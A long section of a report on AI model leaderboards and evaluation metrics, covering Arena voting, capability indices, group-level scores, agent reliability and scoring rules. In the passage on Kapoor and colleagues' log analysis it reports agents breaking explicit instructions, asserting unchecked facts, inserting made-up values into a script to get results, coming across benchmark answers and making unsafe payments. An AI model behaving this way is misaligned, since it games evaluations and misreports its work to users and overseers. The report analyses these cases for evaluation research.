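Circles like this seem to matter little in real votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the one-strength assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Rating models that allow circles predicted unseen votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry.

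Ratings also underestimated how often the stronger of two related models would win. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the ratings predicted, so a model predicted to win 70% of votes would win 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A likely reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so luck and taste affect the vote less. Related models also tied more often.

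Correcting for this barely changes the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to someone who reads the ratings as odds, for example to decide whether a new version improves enough to justify switching.

### From votes to a leaderboard

In Arena's main text leaderboard, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names after the vote, and votes on named models don't count. Arena shows some pairs more often than others because their votes do more to reduce uncertainty in the ratings, so the fit gives each vote a weight of 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. Arena can also add the length and formatting of the answers to the model, which it calls style control, so that a model gets less credit for writing longer answers. (The net improvement in the August table is not a rating of this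 kind.)

A small gap between two models' ratings means that users are split between them. In May 2026, only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena, according to Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They say the first model would beat the fiftieth with a probability of 0.53, but their formula gives 0.57. Either way, the fiftieth model would get more than 40% of the votes.

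Such a split might occur because all users want the same thing but the better answer varies from prompt to prompt, or because some users consistently prefer one model and others the other. A single Bradley-Terry fit treats both as noise around one shared ranking, a problem that *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) also raises.

Separating differences in taste from noise is hard. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) fitted separate rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. On average, a user's Elo ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking, and a user's Bradley-Terry ranking had one of 0.04. The paper concludes that the global ranking is a poor guide for most people. But these users averaged 59 queries each across 20 models, or about six comparisons per model, and even people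 with identical tastes would get quite different rankings from so few votes. The gap between the two correlations also suggests noise, since a Bradley-Terry fit can put a model at the top for winning its only comparison, while Elo moves it by a few points.

Moondra and colleagues grouped about 89,000 decisive votes by language and task instead of by user. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. They then looked for a small set of rankings to replace the global one. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model at least a chosen probability of winning. At a threshold where the global ranking covered 21% of votes, a set of five rankings covered over 96%.

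That comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it. A ranking with widely spaced scores and its exact reverse would together cover most votes, even if users had voted at random. Some of the rankings were also fitted to as few as 50 votes and scored on the same votes. Language groups produced a much wider spread of ratings than random groups of votes did, which is better evidence and suggests that part of the language effect is real.

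### Ranking for more than one kind of user

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual vote totals can't be used to tell whether users form opposing groups. The paper compares two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f.

In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten equal groups with mixed preferences. Half of its users like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each pair by 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry ranks them a, b, c, d, e, f both times.

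If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first try only the three models they like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues ask for rankings with *local stability*, which means that for every k and every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all of the top k. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is more than a third, so the Bradley-Terry ranking fails at k = 3. The order a, b, f, c, d, e passes at every k, even though it puts f third and f loses to every other model by 60 to 40. Such a list works as a set of models to try, but it misleads a reader who wants the one model that most people would like, or who takes third place to mean third strongest.

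Because the two populations produce the same totals, no formula applied to those totals can tell when f belongs near the top. The platform has to ask each user for several comparisons. The proposed method then builds a shortlist in rounds:

1. Sample some users and choose a few models that represent them well.
2. Find the users who still prefer most alternative shortlists to the models chosen so far.
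3. Choose the next models for those users, and repeat until the shortlist is full.

To get a full ranking, the platform can add one model per round and list the models in the order it added them. Another version builds separate shortlists of increasing size and combines them.

For a single shortlist of k models, the mathematical guarantee limits the share of users who prefer an outside model to about 16/k instead of 1/k, so it gives no useful limit for shortlists of 16 models or fewer. The evidence for shorter lists comes from simulations. In the main one, Haghtalab and colleagues took Arena's top 20 models and simulated users in 20 groups, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each group's preferences varied around the Bradley-Terry ranking for its category.

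When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability at k = 4 and k = 5. With more variation it violated it only at k = 5, and with a lot of variation it never did, because no large group of users still agreed. Both new methods satisfied local stability at every k in all three cases.

The ordinary ranking failed at one or two of the 20 cutoffs, in a population that the researchers had built from distinct groups. This shows that the failure can happen with realistic rankings, but not how often it affects real users. The method also assumes that a user always prefers the same one of any two models, whatever the prompt. It can't run on votes that Arena has already collected, because it chooses each user's next comparison from their previous answers.

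### Tables with missing scores

Fitted ratings can also rank models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy benchmark and has no result on a hard one, while model Y scores 95% on the easy one and 40% on the hard one. Averaging the available scores gives X 90% and Y 67.5%, although Y scored higher on the only benchmark they share. Ranking them sensibly requires an estimate of how hard each benchmark is.

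Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

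score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its *discrimination*, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all three sets of numbers together by minimising the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that gives a range for each ability, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

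Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different discrimination:

| Ability | Predicted score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Predicted score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index has no published weights, but each benchmark's discrimination acts like one. For example, a model might score 39% on WeirdML, which corresponds to an ability of 140, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 150. With the two benchmarks' curves fixed, least squares gives the model an ability of about 148. The WeirdML score counts for less because scores there change more slowly with ability.

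The index also doesn't rate candidates as this report defines them. If a developer offers several reasoning settings, Epoch AI takes the highest score on each benchmark, according to its *Included benchmarks*. A model's ability can therefore combine one setting's result in mathematics with another's in coding, and a buyer who deploys a single setting might not get both results.

### What a single ability leaves out

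Every curve in the formula rises with ability, so a model with a higher C_m has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The index therefore cannot represent a model that is better at coding than another but worse at mathematics. It gives such a model an ability in between, which underestimates its coding and overestimates its mathematics. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable in their own field. Missing scores can cause the opposite error. If a specialist has results only in its strong field, its estimated ability will be too high, and the formula will predict good scores on tests it would fail.

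How serious this is depends on how closely benchmarks agree. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Part of that agreement comes from including both old and new models, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A buyer choosing among this year's models can expect less agreement.

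Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* computes the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it represents a general factor. It explains far more of the variance than any other sum, but still only about half. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which probably makes the models look more alike than they are.

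The second sum is only borderline significant. It is higher for models that do well on agentic tasks and badly on vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the title. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

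To show such strengths, Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the benchmark curves from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 in general does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude's advantage in software engineering had lasted through most of its generations. Its shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general values.

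### How much evidence a comparison needs

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested whether a ranking improves when it uses every available benchmark instead of a short selection. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which is 10.3% of the possible scores. They fitted rankings to ten well-known benchmarks, then to the full pool, and checked how well each ranking predicted the order of models on benchmarks they had held back. They held back related benchmarks together, so that no ranking was tested on a near-copy of a benchmark it had been fitted to.

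These are the average rank correlations for models with at least three scores among the ten benchmarks:

| Method | Ten benchmarks | Full pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.819 | 0.827 |
| Fitted curves, equal weights | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Fitted curves, less weight on similar benchmarks | 0.804 | 0.839 |
| Fitted straight lines | 0.823 | 0.849 |

More evidence improved every method slightly. The plain average did almost as well as the fitted curves, and straight lines did better than either. One general ordering seems to predict most benchmarks fairly well, whichever method produces it.

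Making scores comparable helped about as much as adding more scores. Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting test settings. On the 66 held-back benchmarks that remained, this raised the ten-benchmark correlation from 0.743 to 0.791, close to the 0.794 that the full pool gave with nothing removed. After the removal, the full pool's advantage shrank to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant.

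A larger pool also gives more influence to whatever people test most often. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index. Lin and Lin measured the effect of duplication by adding four exact copies of a benchmark to the table. Models moved by a mean of 5.9 places when ranked by the plain average and 1.9 when ranked by fitted curves with equal weights.

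Their own method gives a benchmark less weight when other benchmarks have similar descriptions. It cut the average movement to 0.6 places, although one model still moved 44. It predicted held-back results no better than equal weights did, so its benefit is stability. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, it did slightly worse than equal weights, because the benchmark counted for less for models without those scores. Calculating each model's weights from only the benchmarks it has scores on fixed this.

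None of these methods corrects for developers choosing which results to publish. If a developer leaves out a bad result, the fit estimates the model's ability from the better ones. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, while Lin and Lin's main data come entirely from developers' reports.

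## Averages inside a single metric

The ranking rules described so far start from a table of scores, but each score is usually an average itself. Arena's net improvement, for example, averages five signals over many thousands of sessions with different users and tasks. Rules that use only these averages can't distinguish two models with the same average, even if the models fail different people, do different amounts of harm when they fail, or differ in how predictably they fail.

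### Groups of users

Suppose a service must choose between two models that are both 90% accurate. Model A is 90% accurate for everyone. Model B is 94% accurate for nine users in ten and 54% accurate for the remaining tenth, which also averages 90% (0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54). If A_g is a model's accuracy for group g, two simple formulas show the difference:

worst-group score = min_g A_g

gap between groups = max_g A_g − min_g A_g

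Model A has a worst-group score of 90 and a gap of 0, while model B has a worst-group score of 54 and a gap of 40. The plain average also has a hidden exchange rate, in which one point of accuracy for the large group makes up for nine points for the small one. At the other extreme, the worst-group score rises only when the worst group improves.

*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) studies two systems that inflect Japanese verbs. They were 97.98% and 97.73% accurate, but their errors clustered in a few rare classes of verb. The study uses a third measure, the disparity ratio, which is a group's share of the errors divided by its share of the data. Model B's small group has 46% of the errors and 10% of the users, so its ratio is 4.6.

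A group's score can also leave out some of the group's members. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested tools that guess a voter's demographic group from the voter's name. One language model, Haiku, labelled only 25.0% of Black voters and was right about 67.2% of those, or 16.8% of all Black voters. Its F1 for this group was 0.79 among labelled voters and 0.29 when unlabelled voters counted as missed. A table that reported only the 0.79 would favour a model for leaving voters unlabelled.

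Splitting results by group can reveal gaps and also change the order of the models. Grok-4 ranked high overall but came last for the Afro-Asiatic languages. Artificial Analysis's main index tests models in English, so a buyer who needs Swahili can't learn much from it. The company tests 16 languages separately and reports the results in another index.

### What a zero can mean

Benchmarks that score only task success give zero to every failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks score an agent that declines to answer the same as one that leaks the user's credit card details. Some benchmarks described earlier give zero for a violation, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a harmless failure still gets the same score as a harmful one.

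Kapoor and colleagues searched the agents' logs to understand the scores on their leaderboard. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that matches a written description. The main analysis covers 1,634 logs from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published results).

| Share of runs in which the agent | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
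|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction, failed runs | 67% | 11% | 63% |
| Broke an explicit instruction, successful runs | 45% | 0% | 28% |
| Met an obstacle in the test environment, failed runs | 56% | 44% | 40% |
| Met an obstacle in the test environment, successful runs | 2% | 28% | 11% |

(On SciCode, where whole tasks are rarely solved, a run counts as successful here if the agent passed at least one subtask.)

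The obstacles include crashed browsers and missing files, so some zeros are weak evidence about the model's ability. Successes also differ in how the agent reached them. One AssistantBench agent found the nearest bar and said it was wheelchair-accessible without checking any source. On CORE-Bench, an agent that couldn't get a script to run edited the file and put in made-up values.

In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper. Kapoor and colleagues describe three of these cases, and in two of them the agent continued without using the answer.

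The misused credit cards come from TAU-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Kapoor and colleagues list eight unsafe actions there, three of which involve the wrong payment method. In one, the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. In another, it bought a ticket with the wrong card and could not reverse the payment. Other agents refunded $200 instead of $100, or booked business class for a customer who wanted economy.

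All eight come from a scaffold that the researchers later excluded because its worked examples included tasks from the test itself. They show that agents make such errors, but not how often or which models make more of them. The researchers checked samples of the log tool's flags by hand, for one kind of behaviour per benchmark, and found 87% to 100% correct. They didn't measure how many cases the tool missed.

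Log inspection also showed that some agents scored higher on AssistantBench by guessing, although they were instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the right information. A company that would rather get no answer than a wrong one might prefer the model with the lower score.

### Putting a number on severity

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are. Their safety score is

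safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

A language model reads each log and rates the severity of any violation, which counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. If a task has several violations, only the most severe counts.

This score is also an average, and it can hide the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks gets 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, the same score as an agent that commits a severe violation in 2.5% of tasks. The judge's instructions place exposing personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale. The formula converts that to a weight of 0.5, so two such leaks count the same as one deleted database.

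Rabanser and colleagues argue that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as violating a hard constraint.

Comparing answers in pairs is even less sensitive to rare disasters, since a terrible answer loses one comparison, just as a slightly worse one does. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generating models. Two scores that count the edits needed to reach a reference text put the altered models near the bottom, while the Bradley-Terry ranking, which is based on pairwise comparisons, hardly changed. That stability is useful if the 5% are formatting accidents that someone can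 filter out. For an agent with access to a customer's bank card, the edit-based scores are better suited to the buyer's needs because they are more sensitive to rare, severe failures.

### Success on every attempt

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. A programmer who can test the result and try again needs only one success, which is almost certain within five attempts (99.999%), but a company that processes the same kind of refund every day needs the agent to succeed each time.

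If p_t is the chance of success on task t, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all k attempts is, on average,

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ_t p_t^k

where T is the number of tasks. The average score alone doesn't determine this. An agent with p_t = 0.9 on every task gets a pass^5 of 59%. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest gets 90%. With independent attempts, 59% is the lowest value possible for an average of 90%, so the familiar calculation is a worst case.

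The second agent is easier to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to somebody else. Most leaderboards don't distinguish the two agents. Artificial Analysis repeats each task three or five times on five of the nine tests in its index, but generally averages the attempts. It reports pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test that isn't part of the index. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each task once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so their accuracy figures don't measure repeatability.

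### Measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
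| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between the runs' sequences of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
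| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a solved task got higher confidence than a failed one |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation |

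They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation tasks, which require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. From TAU-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The newest of these models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

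Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on TAU-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled tool errors and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

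Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail. Users need to know this to decide which answers to check. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

These measures need to be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Using only five runs also overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should get 0, but its expected score is 0.2, because five runs can't split exactly in half and sometimes split very unevenly by chance. The overall score is an equal average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score, so all the questions about weights from earlier sections apply to it.

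One objection is that reliability will improve on its own as models get better. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts will succeed five times in a row about 95% of the time, and a perfect agent is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones. A second objection is that some of these qualities are undesirable in certain uses, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest leaving out measures that don't suit the application.

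### Changed inputs

A robustness score compares results on the original inputs with results on altered ones. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, uses the largest drop instead of the average drop:

Δ = max_φ (a₀ − a_φ)

Here a₀ is a model's accuracy on a problem and a_φ is its accuracy after one kind of rewrite, such as adding typos or renaming the variables. If the model loses no accuracy on six kinds of rewrite and 35 points on the seventh, its average drop is 5 points and its largest is 35.

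The average, pass^5 and the worst case can all rank agents differently, as in this invented example:

| Agent | Average success | All five attempts | Worst wording of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: succeeds 90% of the time on every task, with any wording | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| Y: always solves the same 90% of tasks, but only 60% with one wording | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Z: always solves the same 85% of tasks, with any wording | 85% | 85% | 85% |

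Agent Z is last on average success and second on the other two measures. A buyer who wants at least 80% on all three would have to choose it.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, found a large difference of this kind in real models. They altered tasks for agents by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting errors, in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Each altered task still had a solution, although the agent sometimes had to ask for what was missing. These are the results for five of the ten models on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law:

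| Model | Score, original tasks | Score, altered tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash led all ten models on the original tasks and came seventh on the altered ones. Of the 45 pairs of models, 10 changed order, six of them because DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell. On the second benchmark, Toolathlon, every model also lost points, but no pair changed order. So a ranking on the original tasks can be badly misleading or adequate, and you can't tell which from the original scores.

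Relative loss is also a poor basis for ranking, because Kimi-K3 had the smallest loss in the table but was only eighth of ten on the altered tasks. The study used 25 tasks per benchmark, so the 2.5-point gap between the first two models on the original tasks is worth less than one task and calls for caution. A fall of 41 points is far too large to dismiss for that reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the alterations and was also tested on them, which may have helped it.

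*TS-Fault* (2026) ranked 21 models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand, by accuracy on clean data and by robustness to faulty data. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.544. The third most accurate model, iTransformer, was the least robust. The three most robust models ranked 12th, 14th and 16th on clean data.

Part of this comes from defining robustness as the relative increase in error. A model whose error rises from 0.20 to 0.30 counts as more robust than one whose error rises from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the second is still more accurate on faulty data. *TS-Fault* also ranked the models by their average error on faulty data. That ranking didn't follow clean accuracy either, but it put different models last because a few extreme failures dominated the averages of some large pretrained models.

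Small changes to prompts often reorder models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single kind of prompt change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbouring models counts as a change, so this figure measures how often rankings change more than how much.

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) gives a simple rule for when a less accurate model overtakes a better one. Suppose accuracy falls in a roughly straight line as images get noisier. If model i starts at accuracy p_i and loses ρ_i points per unit of noise, it overtakes the initially better model j at

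τ* = (p_j − p_i) / (ρ_j − ρ_i)

provided that ρ_i is smaller than ρ_j. For example, a model that starts at 88% and loses 2 points per unit overtakes one that starts at 92% and loses 6 points once the noise exceeds 1 unit. A buyer who knows roughly how noisy the real images are can therefore choose between the two without any general robustness score.

### The price of finer splits

The case against splitting results is that each part has less data. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a system that screens videos for harmful content, found that it wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe videos whose language it could not identify (16.7%), against 4 of 46 safe English ones (8.7%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the first rate runs from 5% to 45%. With groups this small, the test could reliably detect a difference only if the system wrongly flagged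 almost half of the unidentified group.

Another problem with the worst-group score is that it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate for each of ten groups and the test has 100 people per group. Chance alone moves each group's score by about 3 points, so the lowest of the ten will be around 85% on average, and the gap between the best and worst groups will be about 9 points, which would make the model look unfair even though it is equally accurate for every group. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) found the worst group below the average in every setting it tested, but this means little by itself, because the lowest group can never be above the average and chance alone would usually put it below.

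*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined attempts to improve a model's score on its worst group by rewriting the prompt. When the data was resampled, the worst group stayed the worst only 52% of the time. In one test of GPT-4o-mini on detecting toxic comments, the best rewritten prompt raised the worst group's score by 1.3 points, less than the 2.4 points expected from chance.

Splitting the results more finely also increases the number of comparisons. The sixteen candidates in the August table form 120 pairs, and splitting the results into ten groups would make 1,200 comparisons. If the models were all equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still report about 60 differences.

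A sample of 12 can't show whether a system treats a group fairly, so scores need to be split carefully. Evaluators can choose the groups before seeing the results, as *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* did with language and signs of low financial or health literacy. They can also publish the number of cases beside each score and collect more data for the groups that matter most. Artificial Analysis uses about 400 questions per language in its multilingual test, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 points for a model that scores 80%. A test of that size can reveal that a model fails in Yoruba, but it can't reliably rank two good models with similar scores.

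## When models are tuned, tested and used under different metrics

By the time a model appears in a score table, its developer has usually trained it on one measure and chosen it from several versions by another. The buyer may care about something else again. A ranking can blur four different measurements:

- The *training loss* is the number that the training algorithm lowers by adjusting the model's internal parameters.
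- The *selection metric* is what someone measures to choose one version or one product from several.
- The *test metric* is what an evaluator measures on data that played no part in training or selection, to report how good the chosen model is.
- The *outcome in use* is what happens once the model is at work, such as how many ill patients a hospital treats in time.

There are practical reasons for using different metrics. Most training algorithms need a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, but the number of errors stays the same until a case crosses the decision threshold and then jumps. The outcome in use can't guide the first choice of a model, because it doesn't exist until someone has deployed one.

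### Better ranking, more errors

Suppose a hospital screens 200 people, of whom 100 are ill. A classifier gives each person a probability of illness, and the hospital calls in everyone with a probability of at least 0.5. In this invented example, classifiers A and B sort the same people into bands:

| Band | A: ill | A: healthy | B: ill | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 0 | 85 | 15 |
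| Middle | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0 | 50 | 15 | 85 |

Classifier A gives its three bands probabilities of 0.99, 0.44 and 0.01, and B gives its two bands 0.85 and 0.15. Classifier C sorts people into the same bands as A but is overconfident and gives the middle band 0.90.

For AUC, each pair of an ill person and a healthy one counts as 1 if the ill person scores higher and one half if they tie. Under A, an ill person in the high band scores above all the healthy people. One in the middle band scores above half of them and ties with the rest, which gives 0.75. The AUC is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.90. The training loss is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true outcome. For the cost in use, suppose that missing an illness costs the hospital five times as much as a false alarm.

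| Classifier | Log loss | AUC | Errors among 200 people | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.31** | **0.90** | 40 | 200 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.85 | **30** | 90 |
| C | 0.60 | **0.90** | 50 | **50** |

Model A has the lowest log loss and ties for the best AUC, model B makes the fewest errors, and model C costs the hospital the least. C has the highest log loss and makes the most errors, but all its errors are false alarms.

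The hospital can remove part of the difference by lowering A's threshold to 0.4. It then also calls in everyone in the middle band, and A costs the same as C. The threshold is therefore part of the candidate being ranked, like a reasoning setting. But no threshold brings A or C below 40 errors, so B still leads on errors despite its lower AUC. AUC summarises how a classifier ranks people across all possible thresholds, while the hospital uses only one.

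### Choosing by average accuracy

Training usually starts from random parameters, so the same method gives a different model each time. Developers often compare methods by mean accuracy over several runs. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (Poli and Yilmaz, 2026) describes two methods with the same mean, one of which gives an acceptable model in half its runs and a terrible one in the rest, while the other gives the same mediocre model every time.

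For instance, the first might reach 95% or 55% accuracy and the second always 75%. If the user needs 90%, only the first method is any use. The number of runs needed for at least one success with probability z is

R = ln(1 − z) / ln(1 − P)

where P is the chance that a single run succeeds. With P = 0.5 and z = 0.99, R is 6.6, so seven runs are enough. The second method never succeeds, however many runs the developer pays for.

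Poli and Yilmaz therefore propose ranking methods by the training steps needed to reach an acceptable accuracy with 99% probability. This ranking suits a developer who can train many times and recognise a good result. The second method is better for a developer who can train only once and for whom 55% would be disastrous.

### Ranking the same forecasts under different rules

Some models that predict a number, such as the price of a house, return a whole probability distribution. Most benchmarks score only the mean of that distribution. ScoringBench, which Landsgesell and colleagues first published in March 2026, also scores the distribution itself, using *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution. Infinitely many rules meet this condition, and they penalise imperfect forecasts differently.

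*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses artificial forecasters to show how the choice of metric can change the ranking. One is always 0.1 too high. Another is exactly right over fourteen-fifteenths of the range and wrong by 2 over the rest. The first has the lower mean absolute error (0.10 against 0.13) and the lower mean squared error (0.01 against 0.27). If the metric instead averages the errors raised to the power 0.2, so that large errors count little more than small ones, the second scores better (0.08 against 0.63).

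ScoringBench applies 44 metrics to 51 models. On each dataset, a model trains on at most 2,400 rows and predicts at most 600 others, and this happens five times with different splits. Three of the metrics are:

- *CRPS* (continuous ranked probability score), which compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the actual outcome at every possible value. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS is just the absolute error.
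- The *90% interval score*, which is the width of the model's 90% interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If the interval runs from 10 to 20 and the outcome is 21, the score is 10 + 20 = 30.
- *RMSE* (root mean squared error), which uses only the mean of the predicted distribution.

Lower is better on all three. The entries include 20 versions of one model, RealTabPFN, each of which the researchers fine-tuned (trained a little further) on a different objective. These are the positions of some entries on 8 September 2026:

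| Model | CRPS | 90% interval score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| RealTabPFN tuned on CRLS, a logarithmic relative of CRPS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RealTabPFN tuned on CRPS | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| RealTabPFN tuned on squared error | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| RealTabPFN tuned on the 90% interval score | 26 | 17 | 28 |
| RealTabPFN without further tuning | 24 | 24 | 25 |
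| TabICLv2 | 12 | 5 | 13 |

Landsgesell and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on the scoring rule. That is true of individual models, but the three rankings are very similar overall. The rank correlation between any two of them, calculated from the published positions, is 0.95 to 0.98. The same 28 models fill the first 28 places on all three metrics, and within that group the correlation is 0.84 to 0.93. EXAONE Tabular ranks first under all three rules, but someone who needs reliable intervals and can't use the leading models would miss TabICLv2's fifth place by looking only at RMSE.

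Other comparisons have found much less agreement. ScoringBench cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which rankings by two proper scoring rules for classifiers, the Brier and logarithmic scores, had a correlation of 0.15.

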